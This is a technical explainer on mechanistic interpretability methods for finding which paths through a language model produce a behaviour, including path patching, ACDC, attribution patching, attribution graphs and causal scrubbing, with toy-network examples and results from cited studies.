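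These five rounds cover 698 pairs of sender and receiver, far fewer than the number of paths. However, the number of routes from a receiver to the logits grows as the search moves to earlier layers. MLP 10 has two routes, and if every link among the four MLPs belongs to the circuit, MLP 9 has four and MLP 8 has eight. The experimenters therefore patch all of a receiver's routes together, which shows whether a sender matters through that receiver but not which route carries its effect.

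The search saves time by never tracing paths back through a rejected component, so it risks missing paths that matter. A very small model doesn't require that risk. The two-layer transformer that Gibson and colleagues studied, for example, has only 23 edges and 64 paths. They replaced the vector on each edge with its average over a batch and measured how much the prediction changed, but they could have tested every path almost as easily.

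### Pruning edges automatically

ACDC (Conmy et al., 2023) automates the backward search. It starts with the whole graph and visits components from the output back to the input. At each component, it tests the incoming edges one by one, replacing each edge's value with the one from the corrupted run. If the model's output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge and leaves the corrupted value in place. The remaining edges form the circuit.

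Because removed edges stay corrupted, the result of each test depends on which edges ACDC has already removed. In the earlier network that outputs $\max(p, q)$, corrupting the edge from $p$ changes nothing, so ACDC removes it. Corrupting the edge from $q$ now lowers the output to 0, so that edge stays. If ACDC tested $q$ first, it would keep the edge from $p$ instead. This is better than testing each edge from the same clean run, which would miss both edges, but the resulting circuit still doesn't show that the model has a backup.

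Testing GPT-2 small this way can take one forward pass for each of its 32,491 edges. Larger models have far more parts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, with each token position counted separately. They study a faster method, attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient:

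$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\!\top}\, \frac{\partial Y}{\partial n}\bigg|_{x}.$$

We estimate the effect of node $n$ by multiplying how much $n$ changes between the prompts by how sensitive the outcome is to a small change in $n$. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every node. To score an edge, we multiply the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.

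The estimate is exact if the outcome is linear in the node, which it isn't in the toy network with two mediators. The table compares each path's actual drop from the clean run with the drop the gradient predicts. It also shows the result of averaging the gradient over all inputs from 0 to 1.

| Path | Actual drop | Gradient at the clean input | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 | 6 | 2.5 |
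| $m_1$ only | 5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| $m_2$ only | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| $m_1$, then $m_2$ | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Sum | 20 | 24 | 9 |

The gradient at the corrupted input is 0 for every path because the square is flat there. Averaging the gradient gives scores that sum to the total effect of 9, but this is just another way to divide the interactions among the paths.

Kramár and colleagues identify two common ways for attribution patching to miss important nodes in real models. One is saturation. When a head puts almost all its attention on one token, a tiny change in its query barely moves the attention, so the gradient is close to zero even though a large change could move the attention elsewhere. They address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for later steps. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

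The other problem is cancellation, where a node raises the outcome directly but lowers it through later layers. A small error in estimating either effect can then make their sum look close to zero. To detect this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. Two of the worst misses this corrected were nodes with direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, so a node can evidently have a small total effect even when strong paths run through it.

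#### Accelerated Path Patching

Another way to save time is to discard most heads before the search begins. *Accelerated Path Patching* (APP) does this with a pruning method designed for shrinking models. One version of the pruning method scores heads by their weights and by how much their activations vary. The other uses the difference between their activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, so it favours heads that respond to the task. APP keeps any head that either version selects, because some circuits also need heads that behave the same way on both prompts. It then runs automated path patching on the remaining heads.

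Pruning removed 56% of heads on average across five tasks and four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. This cut the computation needed for the search by 60% to 93%. But the resulting circuits kept 70% of the models' original performance on average, compared with 76% for full path patching. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the faster search found 18 of the 21 heads that the full search found. Its smaller circuit kept 82% of the model's performance, compared with 97% for the full search's circuit.

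A pruned head can't be recovered, even if its paths are strong, but finding fewer heads doesn't always produce a worse circuit. In GPT-2 large, the faster search found about a third of the 73 heads in the full search's circuit for gendered pronouns. Those heads alone kept 80% of performance, compared with 74% for all 73, so the full search is an imperfect standard for judging the faster one. Neither search includes MLPs.

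### Following one path at a time

ACDC and attribution patching score edges or nodes, each of which may be part of billions of paths. Isolating Path Effects (*IPE*; Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) scores complete paths from the embedding to the logits. For each path, it calculates how a change at the start alters what each component passes to the next, without rerunning the whole model.

Let $z_k$ be the input that the $k$th component on the path reads in the clean run, and let $f_k$ be that component's function. The change begins at the embedding $e$ and moves along the path:

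$$\Delta_0 = e(x') - e(x), \qquad \Delta_k = f_k(z_k + \Delta_{k-1}) - f_k(z_k).$$

Each component receives its ordinary clean input plus the change from the previous component on the path. After the last component, the method adds the final change to the clean residual stream and computes the logits. Every other path stays clean, so the result is the path-specific effect with a clean background. A second version starts with $\Delta_0 = -e(x)$, which removes the path's contribution instead of replacing it.

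On the toy network's path through $m_1$ and then $m_2$, switching the input from 1 to 0 gives $\Delta_0 = -1$. Component $m_1$ copies its input, so $\Delta_1 = -1$. The sum that $m_2$ reads falls from 2 in the clean run to 1, so its output falls from 1 to 0 and $\Delta_2 = -1$. The final sum falls from 3 to 2 and the output from 9 to 4, which is the drop of 5 in the table above.

Once the clean activations are stored, the method needs one new evaluation for each component on the path, followed by the readout. The path through heads 3.0, 8.6 and 9.9 takes three component evaluations, compared with 156 for a full forward pass of GPT-2 small.

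#### Deciding which paths to follow

There are still too many paths to test them all, so Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the logits. They score each component's direct link to the logits, keep the components that score above a threshold, and try every possible predecessor of each. A path is complete when it reaches the embedding. They also tried building paths forwards from the embedding, but an unfinished path then has no effect on the logits until later components connect it to them. Estimating that effect with gradients worked poorly in the early layers, where wrong choices do the most damage.

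In the backward search, an unfinished path has a measurable effect. Suppose the search has reached 8.6 → 9.9 → logits. It replaces the whole output of 8.6 and sends the change along this route only. The unfinished path's score is therefore the joint effect of all the paths that end this way, about 209 billion when MLPs are separate nodes. If the score is below the threshold, the search discards them all. Brunello and colleagues justify this by assuming that a complete path contributes at most as much as the unfinished path it extends.

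Cancellation can break this assumption. Suppose components $a$ and $b$ both copy the input, a third component computes $a - b$, and the output copies the result. The third component outputs 0 on every input, so replacing its output has no effect and the search stops there. But when the input changes from 1 to 0, switching only the path through $a$ lowers the output by 1, and switching only the path through $b$ raises it by 1. Each full path therefore has a larger effect than the unfinished path they both extend, which runs from the third component to the output.

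The search can also fail when the assumption holds. Suppose we restore clean values in the corrupted run of the toy network. Restoring $m_2$ raises the output from 0 to 1, so the search keeps $m_2$ and tests the two paths into it. Restoring only one of these paths has no effect, because $m_2$ needs both inputs. The search therefore drops both paths, although together they account for the whole effect of $m_2$.

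Brunello and colleagues start from the clean run, where each of these paths scores 5, so their method would find both. But it would fail in the same way if $m_2$ computed $\max(x, m_1)$, because losing either input alone would then make no difference. Testing pairs of predecessors would solve both examples, but it would take up to 12,090 tests per step for 156 candidates and would still miss groups of three.

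A backward search may be especially likely to miss early components, because it reaches them only through later components that have passed the threshold. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) estimate which subgraph of a given size best reproduces a model's output. They find that a small subgraph, mostly from early layers, can reproduce the most likely next tokens, so missing early components could matter.

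#### Results on two models

Brunello and colleagues found a circuit for the indirect object task that contained 97.5% of the nodes in the circuit Wang and colleagues built by hand, but only 47.6% of its edges. They attribute the difference to the number of possible edges, which grows with the square of the number of nodes. These figures measure how much of the hand-built circuit the search found, not how many other components it included.

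They also entered the method in a public benchmark that ranks edges, builds circuits of different sizes from the ranking, and measures how much of the model's performance the circuits keep. A score above 1 means that the circuits outperform the full model on average. MCQA is a multiple-choice task.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
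| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Gradient estimate | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Averaged gradient | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
| Path effects, corrupted prompt | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Path effects, removal | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

On GPT-2 small, searching for whole paths nearly matched exact edge patching. On Qwen-2.5, the path search did only slightly better than a random ranking on the indirect object task. Brunello and colleagues suggest that it found too few edges for a model with so many more layers. It kept evaluating the same edges as parts of different paths and found few new ones. Lowering the threshold would find more, but the computation required would grow exponentially.

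The benchmark evaluates edges rather than paths, so Brunello and colleagues gave each edge the sum of the scores of all paths that contain it. The table therefore shows whether searching by path helps find good edges, but accurate path scores could still produce a poor ranking of edges.

### Redundant causes and broken chains

Philosophers have long known about some of these failures. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes a standard case in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would have broken even if only one of them had thrown. If a cause is something whose absence would have changed the outcome, neither throw caused the bottle to break. This is called overdetermination, and the network that outputs $\max(p, q)$ is another example.

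Backup heads illustrate a related problem called preemption, in which one cause is active and another would take over if it failed. Disabling the heads already found can expose these backups, but overdetermination is harder to find because testing components one at a time doesn't reveal where to start. Mueller cautions that no one had yet shown exact overdetermination in a large language model, and that redundant components usually add to each other's effects, so each remains detectable. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) does report redundant paths in GPT-2's circuit for the indirect object task.

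Mueller recommends keeping a component if disabling it harms the behaviour *or* if activating it produces the behaviour. This rule finds both components in $\max(p, q)$ and in $p \times q$, but it can still miss components when the two forms are combined. Suppose the output is $r \times \max(p, q)$ and all three components copy the input. Corrupting $p$ in a clean run has no effect because $q$ is still on, and restoring $p$ in a corrupted run has no effect because $r$ is still off. Both tests miss $p$, and likewise $q$, even though corrupting the two together in a clean run lowers the output from 1 to 0.

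Mueller is also concerned that one event can cause a second, and the second a third, without the first causing the third. For example, a boulder rolling towards a hiker makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life. But the boulder didn't save the hiker, who would also have lived if it had never moved. Philosophers say that this kind of dependence is not transitive.

In a transformer, the same thing can happen when one component carries two separate pieces of information. Suppose $a$ copies the input $x$, and $b$ writes two numbers to the residual stream, $u = a$ and $v = x$. Component $c$ reads $u$ and copies it. The output adds $c$ to the $v$ it reads from $b$. In the clean run $x = 1$, so the output is 2. Now corrupt one part at a time:

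| Corrupted part | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Edge $x \to a$ | 1 | 1 |
| Edge $a \to b$ | 1 | 1 |
| Edge $b \to y$ | 1 | 1 |
| Path $x \to a \to b \to y$ | 2 | 0 |

Every edge on the path affects the output, but the path itself has no effect. The signal from $a$ reaches the output only through $c$, and the edge from $b$ to the output matters only because of the value $b$ gets directly from $x$. A search that scores edges would include all three and wrongly report the path as having an effect, a mistake that scoring whole paths avoids.

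Causal chains are transitive in some graphs. Mueller cites a result by Halpern that A affects C through B if every path from A to C passes through B and A can set B to any of its possible values. Single heads and neurons rarely meet these conditions because other paths go around them. No path goes around the whole residual stream at one layer, but it is too coarse to explain much.

Requiring every component to affect the output can also hide how a model builds its intermediate results. Mueller re-examined a published circuit for predicting "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3 in Pythia 70M, a small language model. A layer 3 feature in the circuit promotes the next number in a sequence, but it had no incoming edges. Rerunning the search with that feature's activation as the outcome revealed a chain from features that detect single numbers, to ones that detect lists of numbers, to ones that detect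 increasing sequences. Changing the target also brings in components that may have little to do with the original question. In this case, the search found a feature for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the dataset more than the behaviour.

#### Splitting up the MLPs

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, try to avoid these problems by giving each path its own activation inside the MLPs. They separate what an MLP reads into the attention output and the rest of the stream, $x$, and rewrite its output as

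$$\mathrm{mlp}(\mathrm{attn} + x) = \mathrm{mlp}(\mathrm{attn}) + \mathrm{mlp}(x) + C,$$

where $C$ is whatever is needed to make the two sides equal. They further divide $\mathrm{mlp}(\mathrm{attn})$ by head, prune the resulting graph with ACDC, and look for paths that appear on prompts requiring a particular skill but not on altered versions of those prompts. When they removed the several hundred paths they had linked to a skill, the model rarely produced its original prediction. Removing 500 random paths did much less damage.

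The equation is exact, but $C$ contains all the interaction between the two inputs, and the skill paths don't run through it. In the toy network, $m_2$ outputs 0 if it reads only $x$ or only $m_1$. Its actual output is 1, so all of it goes into $C$. The paths separate cleanly because the equation sets aside the part that belongs to both. The removal test suggests that the paths Chen and colleagues found are important, but not that each path's separate activation measures its contribution.

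### Expanding a model into paths

In a linear network, each path has the same effect whichever other paths are patched, so there is no need to search over paths or choose an order for patching them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that a transformer without MLPs is close to linear if layer normalisation is also set aside, because each attention head is linear once its attention pattern is fixed.

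Let $W_E$ be the embedding, $W_U$ the matrix that produces the logits, and $H_i$ the linear map for head $i$ with its attention held fixed. The identity $I$ represents the residual stream carrying its contents past the heads. A model with two layers computes

$$W_U\Big(I + \sum_j H'_j\Big)\Big(I + \sum_i H_i\Big)W_E,$$

where the primes mark the second layer. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each path:

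$$W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_i W_U H_i W_E \;+\; \sum_j W_U H'_j W_E \;+\; \sum_{i,j} W_U H'_j H_i W_E.$$

A two-layer attention-only transformer with 12 heads per layer has one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 paths through two heads. Their contributions sum exactly to the logits. The direct path can only use the current token to predict the next, for example by raising the logit for "Obama" after "Barack". Elhage and colleagues call each pair of heads on a two-head path a virtual attention head, because together the two heads move information as a single head would.

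However, the maps $H_i$ are fixed only for one prompt. On another prompt the heads attend to different positions, and an earlier head can change where a later one attends by altering its queries or keys. In the small two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, virtual heads seemed to matter little. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, were much more important. They work because a first-layer head writes the identity of each token's predecessor into that token's keys. The expansion of the logits doesn't show this link as a separate path, because the link acts through the attention pattern, which the expansion holds fixed.

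Elhage and colleagues also expand the attention scores. Each score depends on the residual stream at the query and key positions. At each position, the stream entering the second layer is the sum of the embedding and 12 first-layer head outputs, so a second-layer head's score has 13 × 13 = 169 terms. These terms add up to the score but not to a change in the output, because the softmax that turns scores into attention weights is nonlinear.

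### Attribution graphs

The nonlinearity of the MLPs in ordinary transformers prevents this kind of expansion. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce their outputs from a large set of features. Only a small number of features are active at each token, and many correspond to recognisable ideas, such as Copenhagen or "say a word beginning with D". A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

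For an 18-layer model, the substitute with the largest transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error terms that make up the difference. They also freeze every attention pattern and normalisation factor at its value on that prompt. The resulting model has the same activations and logits as the original on this prompt, and its only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold that determines whether each feature is active.

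An attribution graph shows how the active features, tokens and error terms feed one another and the logits. The weight of an edge is the source's activation times a fixed coefficient. This coefficient is a sum over all paths between the two features through frozen attention heads and the residual stream, where each path contributes the product of the linear maps along it. One backward pass per target feature computes the sum without listing the paths. A feature's pre-activation, which is compared with its threshold, is exactly the sum of its incoming edge weights.

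Paths through several features need one more step. If $A$ is the matrix of edge weights, $A^2$ sums the products along all two-step paths, $A^3$ does so for three-step paths, and so on. The series ends because the graph has no cycles, and a matrix inverse gives its total:

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

We can check this on the linear version of the toy network, where $m_1 = x$, $m_2 = x + m_1$ and $y = x + m_1 + m_2$. All six edges have weight 1. The entry from $x$ to $y$ is 1 in $A$ for the direct path, 2 in $A^2$ for the paths through one mediator, and 1 in $A^3$ for the path through both. These entries sum to 4, the network's total effect. The same calculation works for a graph with too many paths to list.

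Before using this formula, Ameisen and colleagues replace each weight in $A$ with its absolute value and scale the weights so that each node's input weights sum to 1. The resulting scores rank nodes by influence instead of dividing up the output. In the earlier example where $a - b$ is always 0, each of the two paths gets an influence of ½ even though they cancel. This protects cancelling paths from pruning, but the scores no longer show whether the paths raise or lower the output.

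Pruning by influence typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes but reduces the share of the behaviour explained by only 20%. The open-source package *circuit-tracer* computes these graphs for other models and lets users test a graph's predictions by changing a feature.

#### What the linear graph can predict

The sums are exact for the given prompt, but they may not predict the effects of changing it or the network's activations. In the toy network's clean run, $m_2$ is active and equals $x + m_1 - 1$. This linear rule correctly predicts that removing either input alone lowers $m_2$ from 1 to 0. For removing both, it predicts −1, but the actual output is 0.

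Ameisen and colleagues tested such predictions in real models. When they disabled one feature and measured how others responded, the responses had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores. The linear model predicted the direction of a disturbance fairly well one layer later, but its errors grew over further layers.

The paths also depend on the type of transcoder. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders collapsed these into features in layer 1. This made the graph easier to read but hid a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features appeared to reinforce each other. If the original model also uses such a chain, the shorter path misdescribes it.

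### What frozen attention leaves out

Freezing attention removes every effect that works by changing where a head attends. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word instead of another. Ameisen and colleagues report that this makes their graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

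The same problem would arise in the indirect object task. The S-inhibition heads shift the name movers' queries away from "John", so with attention frozen, the path through heads 3.0, 8.6 and 9.9 can't carry this effect. The graph could show "Mary" passing through the name movers to the output, but not how the model chose Mary over John. Path patching detects the link between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers by recomputing the attention, so the error comes from the approximation.

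Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add this missing information. An attention score before the softmax is a product of two streams, so if each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\; u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j.$$

Here $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query token, $b_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature at the key token, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's matrix for comparing them. In the Aunt Sally example, important pairs involved a feature for the names of aunts and uncles. Removing this feature from the "Sally" token's keys, in the 3% to 10% of heads that contributed most, made the model predict common names for aunts instead. Fewer than half as many heads were needed when the other heads' attention was frozen, which suggests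 that the other heads normally compensate for the removal.

Knowing why a head attends where it does helps only if we also know which edges pass through it. Two features several layers apart can be connected by exponentially many chains of heads, so even a single edge can contain too many paths to trace separately. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge can then pass through several heads in the same layer, but not through a sequence of heads across layers.

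One of their examples shows why the route matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, features on the "banana" token feed the features that lead to the answer, but one set of heads carries the signal when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Differences between the inputs from "banana" didn't explain the different answers, but changing the colour features that these heads read was enough to turn "Yes" into "No".

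This method's edges now pass through the original MLPs, so they are gradient estimates that may hold only near one prompt. The pairs of features explain a head's score for one token, but a head can also attend to a token because the scores for other tokens are low, and experimenters still have to look for such cases by hand. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) identify the small part of the residual stream that causes a head to attend from one token to another, and trace it back to the components that wrote it. They do this from a single forward pass, without substitute features or patching.

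## Testing claims about which paths matter

A search or an attribution graph gives a list of paths that seem to produce a behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues test such a list by corrupting every path that isn't on it, and they turn the result into a score. They use low scores to find what an explanation has left out.

### The unexplained effect

The score depends on four choices: the computation graph, the set of important paths, the pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and a measure $\delta$ of how far apart two outputs are. As before, $G(x)$ is the ordinary output, and $G_H(x, x')$ is the output with $x$ on the important paths and $x'$ on the rest. The average unexplained effect is

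$$AUE = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x),\, G_H(x, x')\big)\big].$$

We judge the size of the average unexplained effect (AUE) by comparing it with the average total effect (ATE), the change when every path carries the corrupted input. The proportion explained is $1 - AUE/ATE$, which is 100% if the hypothesis lists every path and 0% if it lists none.

In the earlier two-layer network, $f_0$ doubles its input, $f_1$ squares its input, and the output is 12 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. If we list both paths that pass through $f_1$, the patched output is $(2 + 1)^2 = 9$, which leaves 3 unexplained, so the proportion explained is 75%. If we list only the path through $f_0$ and then $f_1$, the output is 4 and the proportion is 33%. If we list only the path straight to $f_1$, the output is 1 and the proportion is 8%. The two paths together explain more than the sum of their separate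 scores because $f_1$ adds their values before squaring.

A hypothesis can also score below zero. Suppose the output is $x + f_0(x)$ and $f_0(x) = -0.8x$, so the output is 0.2 when $x = 1$ and 0 when $x = 0$. If the hypothesis lists only the direct path, the output is 1, which is four times as far from the clean value as the fully corrupted output, so the proportion explained is −300%.

High scores can also be misleading when researchers compare losses instead of whole outputs, as they often do. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Suppose a model choosing between two answers gives the right one a probability of 0.99 on the clean prompt and 0.0001 when every path is corrupted. A set of paths that yields a probability of 0.5, no better than guessing, still explains 93% of the effect on the loss. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using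 the loss of a uniform guess as the baseline in such cases, which lowers the score for these paths to 0%.

### When errors cancel

The AUE compares the outputs on each pair of prompts and then averages the differences. Another common measure averages first and compares afterwards:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{loss of the patched model}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{loss of the original model}]\,\big|.$$

With this measure, a higher loss on one prompt can offset a lower loss on another. For example, suppose a network is meant to add four numbers, the last of which is always +1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. To test the claim that the last number doesn't affect the answer, we replace it with a random draw of +1 or −1. Half of the draws match the original number and leave the error at 2. A quarter replace −1 with +1 and raise the error to 4, and a quarter replace +1 with −1 and lower it to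 0. The average error is still 2, so the false claim passes the test. Comparing the errors prompt by prompt gives an average absolute change of 1.

Averaging first makes sense in some experiments. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine asking a model which of two animals is bigger. The answer depends partly on the model's information about animals and partly on which name is more common. If the dataset also includes questions about which animal is smaller, the bias toward common names favors the right answer as often as the wrong one, and averaging first removes it from the explanation. But the measure can't distinguish effects that the experimenter deliberately balanced from errors that happen to cancel. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score for the indirect object circuit has this weakness because it averages first.

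The average unexplained effect (AUE) can be low even when a hypothesis fails badly on a few prompts, perhaps because the model uses a different mechanism for them. When rare failures matter, the maximum unexplained effect is a better measure than the average.

### What induction heads read

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction heads on a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. After "I missed you so bad I missed you so", the model predicts "bad". On this account, an induction head in the second layer finds "bad" because a previous-token head in the first layer has recorded that "so" came before it.

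The experimenters used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 held-out examples from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They identified head 0.0 as the previous token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. They tested only paths through the two induction heads and left all other paths clean. Corrupting every path through these heads changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average, which served as the baseline.

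In the standard account of induction heads, the value comes straight from the embedding of the word to be copied, the query straight from the embedding of the current word, and the key from the previous token head. Each of the first three columns of the table shows a test of one of these claims, with the other two inputs clean. The last column shows a test of all three together.

| Important paths | Value | Query | Key | Together |
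|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| With positional paths | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| With longer contexts | | | | 55.2% |
| With paths for parroting | | | | 73.5% |

The standard account explained little more than a quarter of what the induction heads contribute. The first revision was based on the attention patterns, which showed that several first-layer heads attend mostly to their own position. These heads therefore output mostly another copy of the current word, which the induction heads might have learned to read. Adding the paths through these heads to the account greatly improved the value and query scores. To test the query, the experimenters computed it on an input with the last token from the clean text and all earlier tokens from the corrupted text.

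The key score barely moved, which suggested that the key also contains information from words before the previous one. Head 0.6 does attend to several recent words. The next hypothesis therefore let the induction heads match a run of up to three tokens instead of a single token. The score for the query and key together rose from 52.5% to 59.5%, so the model seems to match repeated phrases as well as repeated words.

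To find the remaining errors, the experimenters examined individual texts and marked the tokens on which the patched model did better or worse than the original. It tended to do worse on names that had already appeared, such as "Newport". They proposed that head 1.5 also does what they call parroting, which means copying earlier words that are generally likely to recur, whatever came before them. The unexplained effect was a much larger share of the baseline on uncommon repeated tokens (0.777 of 1.444) than on tokens where induction helps (0.219 of 0.907). Parroting requires the head's key to contain the identity of the word to be copied, and adding the paths that carry this information raised the total to 73.5%.

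Some of this rise would probably have occurred whichever paths the experimenters added, since a hypothesis that lists every path scores 100%. Adding the same number of arbitrary paths instead would show how much of the rise to expect from any addition. The evidence for parroting is stronger than the percentage alone suggests, because the parroting hypothesis predicted which tokens the earlier hypothesis would get wrong and also fits the head's attention patterns.

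### Testing what the paths carry

Path patching tests only where information travels, while causal scrubbing also tests what the information is. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a hypothesis matches parts of the network to steps in a simpler, human-readable computation. Under the hypothesis, an irrelevant input can take its value from any other example, and an activation that supposedly represents a feature can take its value from any example in which that feature is the same.

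Suppose we hypothesize that a component checks whether the first number in a list is greater than 3. We can replace its activation on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because both lists pass the check. The algorithm starts at the output and makes as many such replacements as the hypothesis allows, choosing new examples separately for different branches of the treeified network. Path patching is the special case in which the hypothesis makes no claim about features, so the important paths keep the exact clean input. It needs only two inputs, while one of Redwood's tests combined up to 51.

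The extra claims make the test harder to pass. One of Redwood's models checks whether a string of brackets is balanced. A detailed account of what one group of heads reads preserved 88% of the model's performance, and an account of another head preserved 84%. Testing both together preserved 72%. For induction, a simple hypothesis recovered 35% and a refined one 86%. These two induction figures aren't comparable with the 28.2% and 73.5% above, because Redwood used only text where induction was likely to help and compared average losses, which allows errors to cancel.

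Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, or test a claim about a feature that only one example has. Geiger (2025) treats causal scrubbing, path patching and causal mediation analysis as instances of one theory, causal abstraction, which is used to test whether interventions on a simple model predict the results of matching interventions on the network.

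Months after publication, one of the method's authors wrote that they no longer knew how to interpret the percentages. A score of 50% might mean that an explanation is mostly right but lacks some details, or that it is too incomplete to be useful. The author proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues likewise say they haven't linked a low AUE to success at any such task.

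### Planning a rhyme

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used path patching to study how models write rhyming couplets. If the first line ends in "fright", the second might end in "night". The corrupted prompt ends the first line with a word from another rhyme family, such as "fear". They replaced the residual stream at the line break with its corrupted value and counted how often the second line then rhymed with the corrupted word. Of 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B showed a clear effect, rhyming with the corrupted word 63% of the time at the best layer. The largest models in the other two model families also encoded the rhyme at the line break, but patching there had almost no effect.

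To find out how the rhyme reaches the line break, Ma and Rui ranked heads by how strongly they attend from there to the rhyming word. They then patched the top heads together in two stages:

1. Run the clean prompt with the residual stream corrupted only at the rhyming word, and record what each chosen head outputs at the line break.
2. Run the unmodified clean prompt, and insert those recorded outputs at the line break.

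Path patching isolates the route from the rhyming word through the chosen heads to the line break. With five heads patched, all in layers 28 and 30, the second line followed the corrupted rhyme in 57% of samples, which is 90% of the rate from replacing the whole residual stream. Patching MLPs or control sets of heads had no effect.

The 90% figure is imprecise. It comes from only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, and its confidence interval extends past 100%. Five heads also gave the highest rate of any number tested. With five to nine heads, the rate ranged from 44% to 57%, or 70% to 90% of the reference. With 15 heads it fell to 32%, perhaps because the added heads carried conflicting information.

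Unlike the induction study, this experiment corrupts the chosen paths and leaves the others clean. Keeping the five paths clean while corrupting all the others would test whether another route also carries information about the rhyme. Ma and Rui suggest using causal scrubbing to further check whether the model normally uses this information or responds only when an experimenter inserts it.

### Replaying and freezing attention

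Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, asked why a model that knows the answer to a multiple-choice question switches to a wrong one after reading a persuasive passage. In each of four models, they found that one or two middle-layer heads largely determine the choice by copying whichever option they attend to. In Llama-3 8B, restoring the clean output of the main decision head raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.28 percentage points. Restoring only the head's attention pattern, while keeping its values from the persuasive run, raised that probability by 42.10 points.

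The next question was how earlier layers influence these heads. The experimenters compared each persuasive passage with a version that replaced the name of the wrong answer with a generic phrase, for instance "a person" instead of "Christopher Columbus". They patched one earlier attention layer at a time between the two versions, at the tokens of the answer options, and then ran two further tests:

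- **Replay:** record the decision heads' attention patterns in the patched run, and insert them into a run without the earlier patch.
- **Freezing:** apply the earlier patch, but hold the decision heads' attention patterns at their unpatched values.

Let $u$ and $u'$ be the earlier layer's original and patched outputs, and let $A$ be the decision heads' attention patterns. The two tests measure

$$Y(u, A(u')) - Y(u, A(u)) \quad\text{and}\quad Y(u', A(u)) - Y(u, A(u)),$$

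which are the pure indirect and pure direct effects of the patch. It is worth running both tests because they can disagree. If the attention pattern and the other routes combine like $p \times q$ in the earlier example, replay has no effect but freezing removes everything. If they combine like $\max(p, q)$, replay reproduces everything and freezing removes nothing.

Across 868 pairs of prompts, replay reproduced much of the earlier layers' effect and freezing suppressed it. Attention in the decision heads therefore seems to be a major route for that effect. In the astronomy model, by contrast, jointly freezing four later heads prevented almost none of the damage. Many of the 868 pairs share a question, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would. The sample also includes only cases in which persuasion had worked.

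The direction of patching matters. When Sun and colleagues patched eight earlier heads together in Gemma-3 12B, moving activations from the persuasive prompt into the anonymised one closed 12% of the gap between the two prompts' results, while patching in the opposite direction closed 63%.

### Enough paths, but not all of them

A low average unexplained effect (AUE) shows that a set of paths is sufficient, but not that it is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components. Suppose there are five, each voting 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Any three form a majority, so a hypothesis that lists only three has an AUE of zero, whatever the other two do. A hypothesis that lists all five also has an AUE of zero, but researchers prefer the shorter one by default.

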